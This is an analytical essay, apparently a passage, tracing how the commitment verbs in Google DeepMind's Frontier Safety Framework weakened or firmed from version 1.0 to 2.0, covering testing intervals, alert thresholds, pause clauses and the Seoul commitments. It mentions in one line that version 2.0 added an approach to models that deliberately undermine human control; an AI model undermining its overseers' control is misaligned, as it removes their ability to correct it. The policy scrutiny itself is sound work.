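# How the commitment wording of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has changed, 2024 to 2026

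## What the framework is and how to grade its wording

The Frontier Safety Framework is a document that explains how Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, handles severe risks from its most capable AI models. It lists the abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as giving an attacker serious help with a cyberattack. Google DeepMind tests how close its models are to those abilities, and when a model gets close, it prepares safeguards to match.

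Other developers publish documents of the same kind. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. Its survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. The companies began doing so voluntarily, and the laws that now affect these documents came later. Much of a framework's value to outsiders therefore depends on its exact wording. Readers can hold a company to "we will test every new model" much more easily than to "we aim to test", though they could miss the difference when skimming.

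As of late July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page listed four versions of the framework. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* dates from 17 May 2024 and is seven pages long. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* followed on 4 February 2025, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* on 22 September 2025, and the twenty-page *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* on 17 April 2026. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt a safety framework, and 3.1 is the only version it published without a press release.

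### The basic terms

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of capability at which a model could, without safeguards, raise the risk of severe harm. To define one, Google traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause the harm, then identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. In version 3.1, for instance, a model reaches the cyber CCL when it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough for Google to expect additional harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 also has a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe.

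Google uses early warning evaluations to measure how close a model is to a CCL. Because it doesn't test continuously, a model could reach a CCL between two rounds of testing without anyone noticing. Google therefore sets an alert threshold below the CCL. A result at this threshold means the model may reach the CCL before the next round. Version 1.0 confusingly called this a "pass" condition, even though passing is a cause for concern. The gap needed between the threshold and the CCL depends on the testing cadence, meaning how often, or after what events, Google tests. If Google tests less often and models improve at the same pace, the gap must be wider.

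A developer can schedule its tests by the calendar or by how much its models have grown. Google has measured growth by effective compute, which combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computation into one number. Effective compute is only loosely related to model size, but Google roughly estimated in version 1.0 that a sixfold rise goes with a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan, which usually centres on two kinds of safeguard. Security mitigations guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief can strip out any safety training. Deployment mitigations apply to the model in service, and include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and closing abusive accounts. A safety case is a written argument, open to assessment, that these measures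 have reduced the model's severe risks far enough.

The pause clause is the sentence under which development or deployment stops if safeguards are not ready. An exit clause is any wording that lets Google depart from a stated measure without violating the framework.

### Ranking the verbs

People who build to an internet standard have to agree on which parts are compulsory, so Bradner (1997), in *RFC Key Words*, the memo that engineers cite as RFC 2119, fixed the meaning of a few words. MUST means an absolute requirement. SHOULD, or its synonym RECOMMENDED, leaves room for valid reasons to ignore an item, provided the reader understands and weighs the full implications first. MAY means that the item is "truly optional". The official copy from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops these standards, is titled *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. It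 includes the caveat that the force of the words depends on the requirement level of the document they appear in, so a MUST has no binding force in a document that nobody has to follow. Google's "will" appears in a company policy, and how far the law gives it force is a separate question.

Google has never published such a key for its framework. The glossary it added in version 3.1 covers terms such as "safety case" but none of the verbs. The ranking below, strongest first, is therefore a reading of the verbs' ordinary English meanings.

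| Wording | An example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "will", "only after" | Google in version 3.1: "will carry out" periodic risk assessments of certain models | Google omits the act, or does things in the wrong order |
| plain present | Google in version 3.0: "We conduct a risk assessment" | Google does not in fact do it |
| "would" | Google in version 1.0: "would put on hold" | The condition arises and Google does something else |
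| "intend", "aim" | Google in version 2.0: "intend to evaluate" | Google never seriously tried |
| "may" | Google in version 2.0: a response plan "may involve" a pause | Nothing |
| "recommend" | Google in version 2.0, on security levels | Nothing that Google itself does |

Some of these placements are open to argument. A statement in the plain present describes Google's practice only on the day of publication. If Google gave up the practice a year later, the statement would still have been true when written, and Google could reply that it had described its process without promising anything about the future. The plain present can still look stronger than "will", because a false statement of fact is arguably worse than a missed promise. "Would" is ambiguous. "If this happens, we would stop" is close to "we will stop" in everyday speech, but it can also be a forecast about a situation the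 speaker thinks is remote, and the reader can't tell which is meant.

Ranking "recommend" below "may" needs the most justification, because RFC 2119 ranks them the other way round. In a standard, RECOMMENDED is addressed to the engineers who are expected to act on it. When Google recommends a security level, it is describing the minimum that the whole frontier AI field should apply, so Google is both giving the advice and only one of many companies receiving it. A recommendation does arguably give outsiders a standard to judge Google by, since a company looks bad if it ignores its own advice but not if it doesn't do something it "may" do. The order of these two words matters less than how much weaker both are than "will".

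"May" belongs in the ranking only when it describes Google's own conduct. In "models may pose heightened risk", it expresses a possibility about the models and has no bearing on what Google promises.

These differences are easy to miss, even for people who catalogue such documents professionally. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, states in its summary that the framework "requires evaluations" of how near models are to a CCL. Google used the verb "intend" for those evaluations, so a reader who relied on the summary would place the clause three rungs too high.

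The verb "commit" is not in the table. A full-text search finds it in none of the four versions, even as part of "commitment". Google DeepMind does use both words elsewhere. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that "we're committed to responsibly developing our technologies". On its safety page, it writes of "our commitment to protecting our users" and describes the framework as protocols that "ensure" its most advanced models remain reliable and thoroughly tested. All four versions of the framework open more modestly, describing it as a set of protocols that "aims to address" severe risks.

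A company that writes "we will" has made a promise, whether or not it also calls it a commitment. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, writes "We commit to" in a sentence of its policy about developing tests before it deploys frontier coding models. Meta writes that it "will stop" development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Both excerpts appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Magic does not seem to have bound itself any more tightly than Meta has. Google has been open about using softer words, and when it announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) called its security levels "recommendations". So the contrast to watch in Google's texts is between "will", "aim" and "recommend".

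### Who acts, when, who judges, and the way out

How strongly a promise binds depends on at least five things: the verb, the person or body that has to act, the event that triggers the duty, who judges whether the duty has been met, and any exit clauses. "We will take appropriate measures" has the strongest verb in the table but commits the company to almost nothing. It has no trigger, so the measures can never be late, and the company decides what counts as appropriate, so no measure can be shown to fall short.

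A sentence from version 3.1 shows how much the other four parts matter. Under it, external deployments of a model that has reached a misuse CCL take place "only after" the "appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk (the risk that remains with safeguards in place) acceptable.

The verb form is as firm as any in the framework because it fixes an order of events without mentioning Google's intentions. The trigger is also fairly clear, although Google itself determines whether a model has reached the CCL. A body inside Google, not named in the sentence, makes the judgement, and its standard is "acceptable". Google allows it to consider, among other things, the capabilities and safeguards of models that rivals already offer. An outsider with good information could discover that Google had released a model that had reached the CCL with no review, but would have great trouble showing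 that a review had come to the wrong answer.

A commitment with a weak verb and a number may be easier to check than one with a firmer verb and no number. In version 1.0, Google was only "aiming" to test its models, but it gave a specific interval, every sixfold increase in effective compute. Anyone who knew the figures could check whether Google had met that aim. Outsiders mostly don't know them, which reduces the benefit.

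Some exit clauses give Google more room than others. The narrowest are qualifiers such as "as needed" and "where appropriate". Broader ones let Google either apply a measure or decide that something else is adequate. The broadest exit is Google's freedom to revise the framework itself. In every version, Google expects the framework to "evolve substantially", and nothing in the four texts stops Google from replacing a promise it no longer wants to keep. If Google keeps publishing new versions, as it has so far, readers can compare them and see what was replaced.

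### A published method: affordance analysis

The closest thing to an established method for reading safety policies this way comes from a paper on OpenAI's counterpart to Google's framework. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the April 2025 version using tools from affordance theory, which began in ecological psychology and deals with what an object makes possible for the people who use it.

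The first half of the analysis sorts what a document does to a possible action into six categories: it can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow the action. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strong categories because nobody can work around them. The second half covers the conditions under which an action becomes possible for a given person: whether they perceive the option, whether they have the skill to use it, and whether their culture and institutions treat it as legitimate. Its example is a football, which makes a game possible only if someone finds it, can play, and has others who want to play too.

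Coggins and colleagues then labeled quotations from OpenAI's text by what each meant for a particular actor, either the chief executive, an internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's safety committee. The label can differ by actor. For example, OpenAI had written that its leadership can make decisions without the advisory group's participation, which allows the chief executive to bypass the risk evaluations and refuses the advisory group any power to block a bypass.

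They found that OpenAI's text requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none. It gives no priority to 21 of the 24 risk categories in a standard catalogue. It encourages deployment of models with "medium" capability for severe harm and allows the chief executive to deploy even more dangerous ones, especially if other developers have done so. They conclude that the document does not guarantee any risk mitigation practice.

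The finding that OpenAI's framework makes no demands is less striking than it sounds, because it rests partly on the framework being "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of every voluntary policy, however firmly worded. If no such document can demand anything, "we will test" and "we aim to test" both count as requests, and the method cannot distinguish a tightened clause from a loosened one. The finding on "medium" capability also depends on an inference. OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" labels because they played no operational part, which arguably allows deployment at those levels without encouraging it. Coggins and colleagues note that they analysed only OpenAI's text and only three actors within the company.

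Their habit of asking what a sentence does for each person is also useful for Google's framework, especially on the question of who judges. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is also too coarse for this purpose, but in a different way. It gives each topic one label for all the companies, describing the halting of development as a matter of "commitments" and outside oversight as a matter of "intentions". Comparing four texts from a single company requires finer steps than either provides, so the verbs have to be ranked separately.

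### The test case

Applying each version to the same situation makes them easier to compare. Suppose Google has a model with eight times the effective compute of the last one it tested. The model crosses the alert threshold for cyber capabilities, and later reaches the cyber CCL itself before the safeguards are finished. A rival is already selling a similar model with weaker safeguards.

Each detail of the scenario is meant to test a particular kind of clause. The eightfold rise exceeds the sixfold rise in version 1.0, so the model is overdue for testing on any schedule of that kind. If Google's rough estimate for a sixfold rise extends smoothly, the new model would be between 2.2 and 2.9 times as large as the old one, which is a large but plausible increase. The alert threshold tests what Google must do before the danger is real. The unfinished safeguards test the pause clause, if there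 is one, and the rival tests the clauses that release Google from its commitments. Cyber is a convenient domain because all four versions have a CCL for it. Google redefined that CCL in version 2.0 and again in 3.0, so the scenario assumes that the model reaches it as each version defines it.

Google has faced a roughly similar decision. On 30 September 2026 it said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and give it a restricted release, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But a company can hold a model back for reasons its framework never mentions. The test case covers only whether Google would have to have tested the model by now, what it would have to do at the alert threshold, whether it would have to stop development or delay release at the CCL, and whether the rival's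 product would change any of those answers. If a version's wording supports two opposite answers to one of these questions, an outsider could not hold Google to either.

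## May 2024: version 1.0 aims at a testing schedule and says Google would hold models back

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024 as an "exploratory" document. Google wrote that it was "piloting" the framework and aimed to implement it by early 2025, so some of the firmly worded sentences describe a system Google had not yet built. The central part is about a page long and has three steps: Google defines the CCLs, tests its models against them, and applies safeguards when a model gets close to one.

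Version 1.0 uses the firm phrase "we will" nine times, but nearly always about preparation. Google says it will define tests, design them with a safety buffer, expand its list of CCLs, draw up response plans and publish revisions "as appropriate". Only one of the nine sentences is about applying a safeguard to a model, and Google describes that safeguard simply as "appropriate".

### The testing schedule

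Google writes that the capabilities of frontier models "are tested periodically", which almost any interval would satisfy. It gives specific intervals only as a goal, saying that it is "aiming to evaluate" its models each time effective compute rises sixfold, and also after each three months of progress in fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model after its main training run.) If Google tested once a year, it would miss both targets but would still be testing periodically, and it could say that it had aimed to test more often.

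Google's estimate that a sixfold rise in effective compute goes with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large is roughly consistent with arithmetic. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. If a developer uses six times the compute and scales both equally, each grows by the square root of six, or about 2.45 times. Some of the rise in effective compute usually comes from better algorithms, which don't make the model bigger, so they would lower the figure towards 2.

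In another footnote, Google bases the safety buffer on the same two numbers. The early warning evaluations will be tests that Google is "confident will be passed before the model is 6x in effective compute" or three months of fine-tuning away from the CCL.

The buffer has to match the interval. Suppose, for example, that a model would reach the CCL at 600 units of effective compute, so the alert threshold is 100. Google tests a model at 99 units and gets no alert. If it tests again after a sixfold rise, the model is at 594 units, and Google gets its warning just before the CCL. If it waits for an eightfold rise, the model is at 792 units and has already passed the CCL. The later test misses the CCL only if the last tested model was between 75 and 100 units, since eight times anything lower is less than 600. But Google wouldn't know whether the model was in that range, because nobody knows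 exactly where the CCL lies until a model reaches it.

Google's firm commitment that it "will" design tests with an adequate buffer depends on a weaker one. A sixfold buffer is adequate only if Google tests at every sixfold rise, which it merely aims to do. Google also judges the buffer by its own confidence in a forecast, which outsiders can't easily check.

Neither interval is tied to a product launch, so Google could train a model with five times the effective compute of the last one, release it within three months, test it afterwards, and still meet its aim.

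### The response plan and the pause clause

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google "will formulate a response plan" based on its analysis of the CCL and the test results. This is one of the firmest clauses in version 1.0, with a definite trigger and a definite action, but the action is only to write a plan. Google sets no deadline for the plan, doesn't list what it must contain, and doesn't offer to publish it. Elsewhere, Google commits to more than planning by writing that it will "apply appropriate mitigations to models that reach evaluation thresholds", but it alone decides which mitigations are appropriate.

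Under the pause clause, Google "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" if a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready. Google *will* write a plan *when* a model reaches the threshold, but it *would* hold the model back *if* the safeguards are late. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which announced the framework, described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models", so Google may have chosen "would" because late safeguards seemed a remote problem. It may also have been reluctant to promise a pause.

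Because that clause uses the word "or" twice, Google can pause either deployment or development while continuing the other, or it can pause neither and implement "additional protocols" instead. The framework's only example of such a protocol is a more precise set of early warning evaluations.

Responding to an alert with more tests is sensible because the alert is meant to come before the model is dangerous. In the example above, the alert goes off at 100 units. If Google then developed a finer test that went off at 300, and the model did not trigger it, Google could let effective compute almost triple before it had to stop. A strict rule to halt at every alert would delay development a lot for little extra safety. However, Google sets no limit on how often it can respond this way, and no standard for how good the finer tests must be.

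Google's stated purpose does limit the choice. Google would take these steps "to ensure models will not reach CCLs without appropriate security mitigations", and to ensure that models with those capabilities "will not be deployed" without appropriate deployment mitigations. Security has to be in place by the time a model becomes dangerous, because a thief can steal a model that Google has never released, whereas refusals and misuse monitoring can wait until the model is deployed.

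The purpose could grammatically apply to the "additional protocols" alone or also to everything before them. If it applies only to the protocols, Google could respond to missing security measures by delaying release while it carried on training, which would do nothing to stop the model from reaching the CCL with poorly protected weights. If it applies to the whole sentence, Google could not respond this way, because any step it picked would have to serve the purpose. The wider reading makes better sense, since Google would presumably pause a model for the same reason that it would add protocols. That reading also makes the clause considerably stronger than the "or" suggests, because Google would have to choose a method that could work.

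Even on the wider reading, "to ensure" describes what Google would try to achieve. If Google ran finer tests in good faith and the model still reached the CCL before security work was finished, Google could reply that its protocols had failed but that it had kept its word. Google doesn't specify what it would do next.

### Safeguards that belong to no capability level

All of this depends on the word "appropriate", but Google does not say in version 1.0 which safeguards are appropriate for which CCL. Google describes five levels of security, from 0 (standard industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication) to 4 (weights generally inaccessible to any human), and four levels of deployment mitigation, from 0 to 3. But it says only that the security levels "may be applied", and it calls the deployment options "illustrative".

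The seven CCLs are in a separate table that doesn't mention the safeguard levels. The numbers in the CCLs' names, as in "Cyber enablement level 1", are unrelated to the security level numbers. Google DeepMind left matching CCLs to safeguards for later, saying it "will develop mitigation plans" that connect the two.

This gap makes the effect of the pause clause almost impossible to predict, because the clause applies only when mitigations "at appropriate levels" are not ready. If a model approaches a cyber CCL and Google decides that level 0 is enough, the safeguards are already ready and the clause doesn't apply. If Google decides on deployment level 3, it needs high confidence that nobody can access the capability. Google describes the technical options for that level as "currently an open research problem", so it would have to hold back the release until somebody solved the problem. Google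 would choose the level after seeing the test results, and the clause could then require no delay or an indefinite one.

The strictest condition in version 1.0 is in this optional part. At deployment level 2, Google uses a safety case to set a target for how well the safeguards must withstand attack. A red team (people who attack the system on purpose) checks the safeguards against that target, and Google deploys a model "only after" testing shows that they meet it. Google did not assign level 2 to any CCL, which makes the promise weaker.

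Google had reasons for leaving the levels open. Dragan and colleagues wrote that stronger safeguards can slow innovation and reduce access, and that a mitigation plan should consider "the overall balance of benefits and risks". They also said that work on calibrating safeguards to CCLs would continue. Wanting more evidence before fixing safeguards for capabilities that no model yet has is reasonable. But if Google counts benefits when deciding which safeguards are appropriate, a very useful model could get weaker safeguards than a less useful one that is equally dangerous.

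Version 1.0 gives no outsider a definite role in any of these judgements. It says Google was "exploring internal policies" on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached an alert threshold, and would "explore" how to involve independent third parties.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after version 1.0 appeared, Google and fifteen other companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which used much firmer language than version 1.0. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments together. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, this applied to companies "unless they have already done so", as Google had.

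Under Paragraph IV of the commitments, each company will set out the processes it intends to follow if a model's risks meet or exceed the thresholds the company has set. These include processes to continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". "In the extreme", "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

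Google therefore accepted the verb "commit" in Seoul, which it had left out of its own framework. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments also does not include the framework's alternative, "or implement additional protocols", so a company that cannot reduce the risk far enough with safeguards commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

In other ways, version 1.0 is more demanding than the Seoul commitments. Google's pause clause applies as soon as a model reaches an alert threshold and the safeguards are not ready, while the Seoul promise to stop applies only when adequate safeguards are not possible. Safeguards that are six months late could therefore trigger Google's clause without meeting the Seoul condition. The "only if" wording in paragraph IV of the Seoul text does cover late safeguards, but it describes processes that the companies "intend to follow", which is weaker than "commit".

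The companies also set their own thresholds and make their own assessments. The Seoul thresholds mark the point at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The natural reading is that the CCLs are Google's Seoul thresholds, since the framework does what the commitments call for. But in version 1.0 Google says only that models at a CCL "may pose heightened risk" without safeguards, not that the risk would be intolerable.

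Two of the other Seoul promises cover points missing from Google's text. The companies "will" assess the risks of their models "including before deploying" them, whereas version 1.0 doesn't tie any test to a release. They may change their approach as the science develops, but they will explain any change publicly, "including their reasons". In version 1.0, Google offers to publish substantive revisions "as appropriate" and doesn't mention reasons.

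The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so they added no legal penalty, but they gave critics a sentence to quote against Google that was not in the framework. To use it, critics would still have to show that Google's thresholds had been crossed and that no safeguards could bring the risk back down. Most of the evidence for both would be inside Google.

### Two early readings and a reply from Google DeepMind

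Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes critiques of AI companies' safety plans, published *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024) the day after Google released the framework. He argued that the document contains no commitments. The testing schedule was only an aim, and nothing connected the safeguards to the test results. He noted that Google used "the word 'aim' a lot and the word 'commit' never". Some form of "aim" appears seven times.

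He thought the testing plans seemed reasonable and that it was helpful of Google to describe them, but he objected that a company shouldn't get much credit for plans it hasn't promised to carry out. He also made the stronger claim that the framework was "not precise enough to be possible to commit to". Google could have promised to test regularly, but it could not have promised to apply the right safeguards at each CCL, because it had not worked out what they were.

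By contrast, the August 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted Google's framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the three existing examples of "detailed public commitments" that covered the main elements agreed in Seoul. METR placed Google's pause clause under a heading about commitments to stop, and wrote that all three frameworks "require" evaluations when effective compute has risen significantly.

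METR also quoted the companies' policies one after another, so readers can check this description. The wording below is from the policies as they stood in August 2024.

| Company | When it tests | If safeguards are not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "will conduct an evaluation" at every 4x in effective compute and every 3 months | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" |
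| OpenAI | "will be running these evaluations continually", including at any rise above 2x | "will not continue with deployment of that model" until mitigations reduce the risk |
| Google | "aiming to evaluate" at every 6x and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "would put on hold" deployment or development, or implement additional protocols |

Google has both the longest testing interval and the weakest verb. A 64-fold rise in effective compute would mean about six rounds of tests at OpenAI's interval, three at Anthropic's and two at Google's. Google's longer interval isn't necessarily less safe, because Google proposed a wider buffer to go with it. The weaker verb is harder to justify. "Require" fairly describes what Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about testing intervals, but Google only stated an aim.

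METR was looking for what the three policies had in common, which tends to obscure differences in verbs. METR was also not an outsider, since Google had thanked it in version 1.0 for its expertise on this type of policy, though that is no reason to doubt its good faith.

A Google DeepMind employee replied to Stein-Perlman in the comments and cleared up two ambiguities. The employee was evidently Rohin Shah, who helped develop the framework, since Stein-Perlman credited part of the reply to "Rohin" in a later edit. He explained that "deployment" means external deployment unless Google states otherwise, so the pause clause does not stop Google from using a dangerous model internally. He also said that "3 months of fine-tuning progress" was "just poor wording" and that Google meant it to cover models already in service too, which can improve through better prompts and the software around them.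 The framework itself includes neither clarification.

In the reply, the employee did not claim that the critic had missed any commitments, but said that Google preferred "to try it out for a while and iron out any issues" because the science was at an early stage. The employee was glad that Google's leadership thought carefully about which commitments it was willing to make, and pointed out that Google was already running the tests without having officially promised to.

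In August 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), who had all worked on the framework, wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that commentators had "(accurately)" observed that the framework does not include commitments. They argued that best practices would need to evolve and that what mattered was "whether the work is actually done". As evidence that it was, they cited the dangerous capability tests that Google DeepMind had run and reported for Gemini 1.5, which they considered sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

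One reader of the LessWrong copy of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* objected that the promise to formulate a response plan meant only that Google would take "some unspecified action, rather than none". The reader also argued that the early state of the science was a reason for more caution. If nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, a company building them should at least be able to say what would make it stop.

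A company that promises specific safeguards too early may find that they are the wrong ones, and then has to either keep a bad safeguard or break its promise. This is a good argument against committing to the details of deployment level 3 in 2024. It is a much weaker argument against promising to test on a schedule, because Google already had the tests and was running them. The record on Gemini 1.5 shows that Google could do the work without a promise, but without one, outsiders have no commitment to cite if Google later does less. Google removed the schedule in the next version.

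The text supports Stein-Perlman's reading far better than METR's, and people who helped write it agree with him. His claim is still slightly too strong. If a model reached an alert threshold and Google wrote no response plan, Google would have broken a promise, whether or not it had called that promise a commitment. But the promises that Google could clearly break concern tests and plans. It left itself a way out on when to test, what safeguards to apply and whether to stop.

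### The test case under version 1.0

The model in the test case has eight times the effective compute of the last one tested, so its test is overdue under the schedule in version 1.0. But to show a breach, an outsider would have to prove that Google never seriously tried to keep to the schedule. The delay happens to do no harm in this case, because the model crosses the alert threshold before it reaches the CCL.

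At the alert threshold, Google has to write a response plan, which is the clearest duty in the test case. It also has to apply appropriate mitigations, but it can decide what those are.

The model then reaches a cyber CCL before the safeguards are finished, for instance by becoming able to help an amateur carry out attacks that disrupt critical national infrastructure. If security measures are missing, Google has already failed at the purpose of the pause clause, which was to keep the model from getting this far without them. Google could still argue that it had tried and that "would" was never a guarantee. If only the deployment safeguards are missing, Google can keep developing the model and using it internally but would not release it. It could also decide that its existing filters are appropriate for this CCL, in which case nothing is missing and it can release the model immediately.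 Version 1.0 allows both withholding and releasing the model, so an outsider could not hold Google to either.

The rival's product matters least, because version 1.0 has no clause that lets Google relax its safeguards when a competitor already sells a similar model. Google could perhaps argue that the rival's product is part of the "deployment context", which it takes into account in a response plan, but nothing in the wording would support that argument.

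## February 2025: version 2.0 drops the schedule and turns measures into recommendations

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit, which was the deadline companies had agreed to in Seoul for publishing their frameworks. The pilot was over by then. According to *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's post announcing the new version, Google had already implemented the framework in its governance of models such as Gemini 2.0. After almost nine months of practice, Google turned its aims into promises for some decisions about release and internal approval, but weakened its commitments on testing and pausing.

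In the post, Google named three key updates: recommended security levels for the CCLs, a more consistent procedure for deployment mitigations, and an approach to models that deliberately undermine human control. It didn't mention removing the testing schedule or weakening the pause clause. The table below shows the main changes beside the wording they replaced.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Effect |
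|---|---|---|---|
| When Google tests | "aiming to evaluate" every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "intend to evaluate" the most powerful models "regularly" | Weaker |
| Safety buffer | "will design" tests that give an adequate one | "may" test more often or move the alert threshold if the buffer is too small | Weaker |
| Safeguards fall short | "would put on hold" deployment or development, or implement additional protocols | the response plan "may involve" a hold | Weaker |
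| Security | levels "may be applied", none matched to a CCL | a level for each misuse CCL, which "we recommend" | More specific, but not a promise |
| Release | "only after" safeguards meet a target, at one optional level | "only after" a governance body finds the safety case adequate, for every misuse CCL | Firmer |
| Approval of response plans | no body named | "will be reviewed and approved" by bodies such as three named councils | Firmer |
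| Telling authorities | "exploring" policies on alerts | "aim to share information" | Firmer verb, later trigger |
| Other companies' conduct | no clause | adoption "may depend" on it | New exit |

### Testing "regularly"

Google weakened the commitment by removing both the sixfold interval and the three-month interval, and version 2.0 never uses the term "effective compute". Google also narrowed the clause from "our models" to "our most powerful frontier models", without saying how it picks them. The change from "aim" to "intend" makes little difference because the two verbs are about equally weak.

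Google also intends to test any of these models that might show an "exceptional increase in capabilities" compared with earlier ones. This new trigger is useful because it could catch a sudden jump that a fixed interval would miss, but Google has to suspect the jump before it tests for it, and Google decides which increases are exceptional.

Version 2.0 weakened the safety buffer more than the schedule, because Google had firmly promised an adequate buffer. The alert threshold still has to give a warning before the next round of tests, but nobody outside Google now knows when that round will be. In the earlier example, the CCL was at 600 units of effective compute, so the sixfold interval put the threshold at 100. If tests are run "regularly", a threshold of 100, 300 or 500 could be correct, depending on Google's plans. Google now says only that it "may" test more often or adjust the threshold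 if progress makes the buffer too small, so it could notice the problem and do nothing without contradicting the text.

A smaller change concerns how hard Google tries to draw out a model's capabilities in tests. In a footnote to version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that a model's capabilities include those it would gain from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding". (Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or work in many steps.) In version 2.0, Google says it will "seek to equip" the model with appropriate scaffolding during tests. A test that left out an obvious tool would not have measured capabilities as version 1.0 defined them, but under the new wording Google could defend such a test by saying it had tried to equip the model. The new wording is arguably more realistic, since testers can't anticipate everything that users will build around a model.

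### Whether an aim is worth keeping

If the schedule was never a commitment, deleting it may not have taken much away. Google's safety researchers had agreed in 2024 that version 1.0 contained no commitments, and because the schedule said only that Google was "aiming to" meet it, an outsider could not have proved a breach.

But people outside Google treated the numbers as a plan. On the day version 1.0 came out, Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, wrote that Google's models "will be reevaluated" at every sixfold increase in computing power or after three months of fine-tuning. That overstated the commitment, but it shows that the numbers were useful because readers could remember them and later ask whether Google had kept to them.

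Suppose Google reports tests of a model in January, keeps fine-tuning it, and reports the next tests in October. Under version 1.0, a critic could point out that Google had aimed for three rounds in that time and apparently managed one. Google would then have an apparent shortfall to explain, though it might have a good explanation, such as unpublished tests. Under version 2.0, a nine-month gap is compatible with "regularly", and so is a two-year gap if Google repeats it.

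The three-month figure was probably more useful to outsiders than the compute figure, because they can compare dates but rarely know a model's effective compute. A Google employee who thought a test was late could have cited either figure to a manager, but "regularly" gives them little to cite.

The way models were improving at the time supports a serious case for flexibility. In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, described two developments since the first version. New models were becoming more capable by doing more computation while answering a question, and companies were starting to build agents, which use tools and carry out tasks for people. He said safety evaluations and mitigations therefore had to evolve, but he was speaking about evaluations in general and did not give this as the reason for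 dropping the sixfold interval.

It would still be a reasonable explanation. Effective compute measures what goes into building a model. A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it work on each problem for much longer, without a corresponding rise in effective compute. A sixfold rule could then miss an important change, and could also make Google's testers spend time on a larger model that is no more dangerous than the last. Google's new trigger for exceptional increases is based directly on capabilities, which fits the problem better.

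This argument supports adding triggers much more than it supports removing them. The schedule in version 1.0 set a minimum, so Google was free to test sooner. The three-month interval would also have caught many improvements that effective compute missed, at least while Google was still fine-tuning the model. If effective compute had become a poor measure, Google could have replaced it with a measure of overall capability. Google researchers later developed one with Epoch, a research organisation, and *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) says that it helps Google decide which models are most important to assess. Such a measure could support a new interval, though Google didn't have it ready in February 2025.

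Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who had also reviewed version 1.0 and other companies' frameworks, counted the loss of the numerical testing schedule as one of version 2.0's steps back. He accepted that sixfold was already a long interval and that any fixed rule will sometimes be foolish, but he thought hard commitments were necessary because outsiders could trust the companies so little. Google had only stated an aim on testing, never a hard commitment, so his argument is mainly a reason to have made the old schedule firmer. It also counts against deleting the schedule, because giving up a stated aim moves a company further from a commitment.

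Google gave no reason for the change in either the framework or the announcement. It did explain in footnotes why it extended its release procedure to every CCL and why it removed the "autonomy" risk domain. Google had promised in Seoul to explain changes to its approach and give its reasons, so its silence on testing and pausing seems inconsistent with that promise. Two months after the announcement, Google (2025) described the framework to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects companies' reports under a G7 code of conduct. It repeated that it "may" run early warning evaluations more often, but again gave no interval.

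### A hold that the plan "may involve"

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google "will assess" how close the model is to the CCL and what risk it poses, with help "as needed" from experts inside and outside the company. The assessment will inform a response plan. This is about as firm as the equivalent clause in version 1.0 and slightly more informative, because Google now describes the analysis that comes before the plan.

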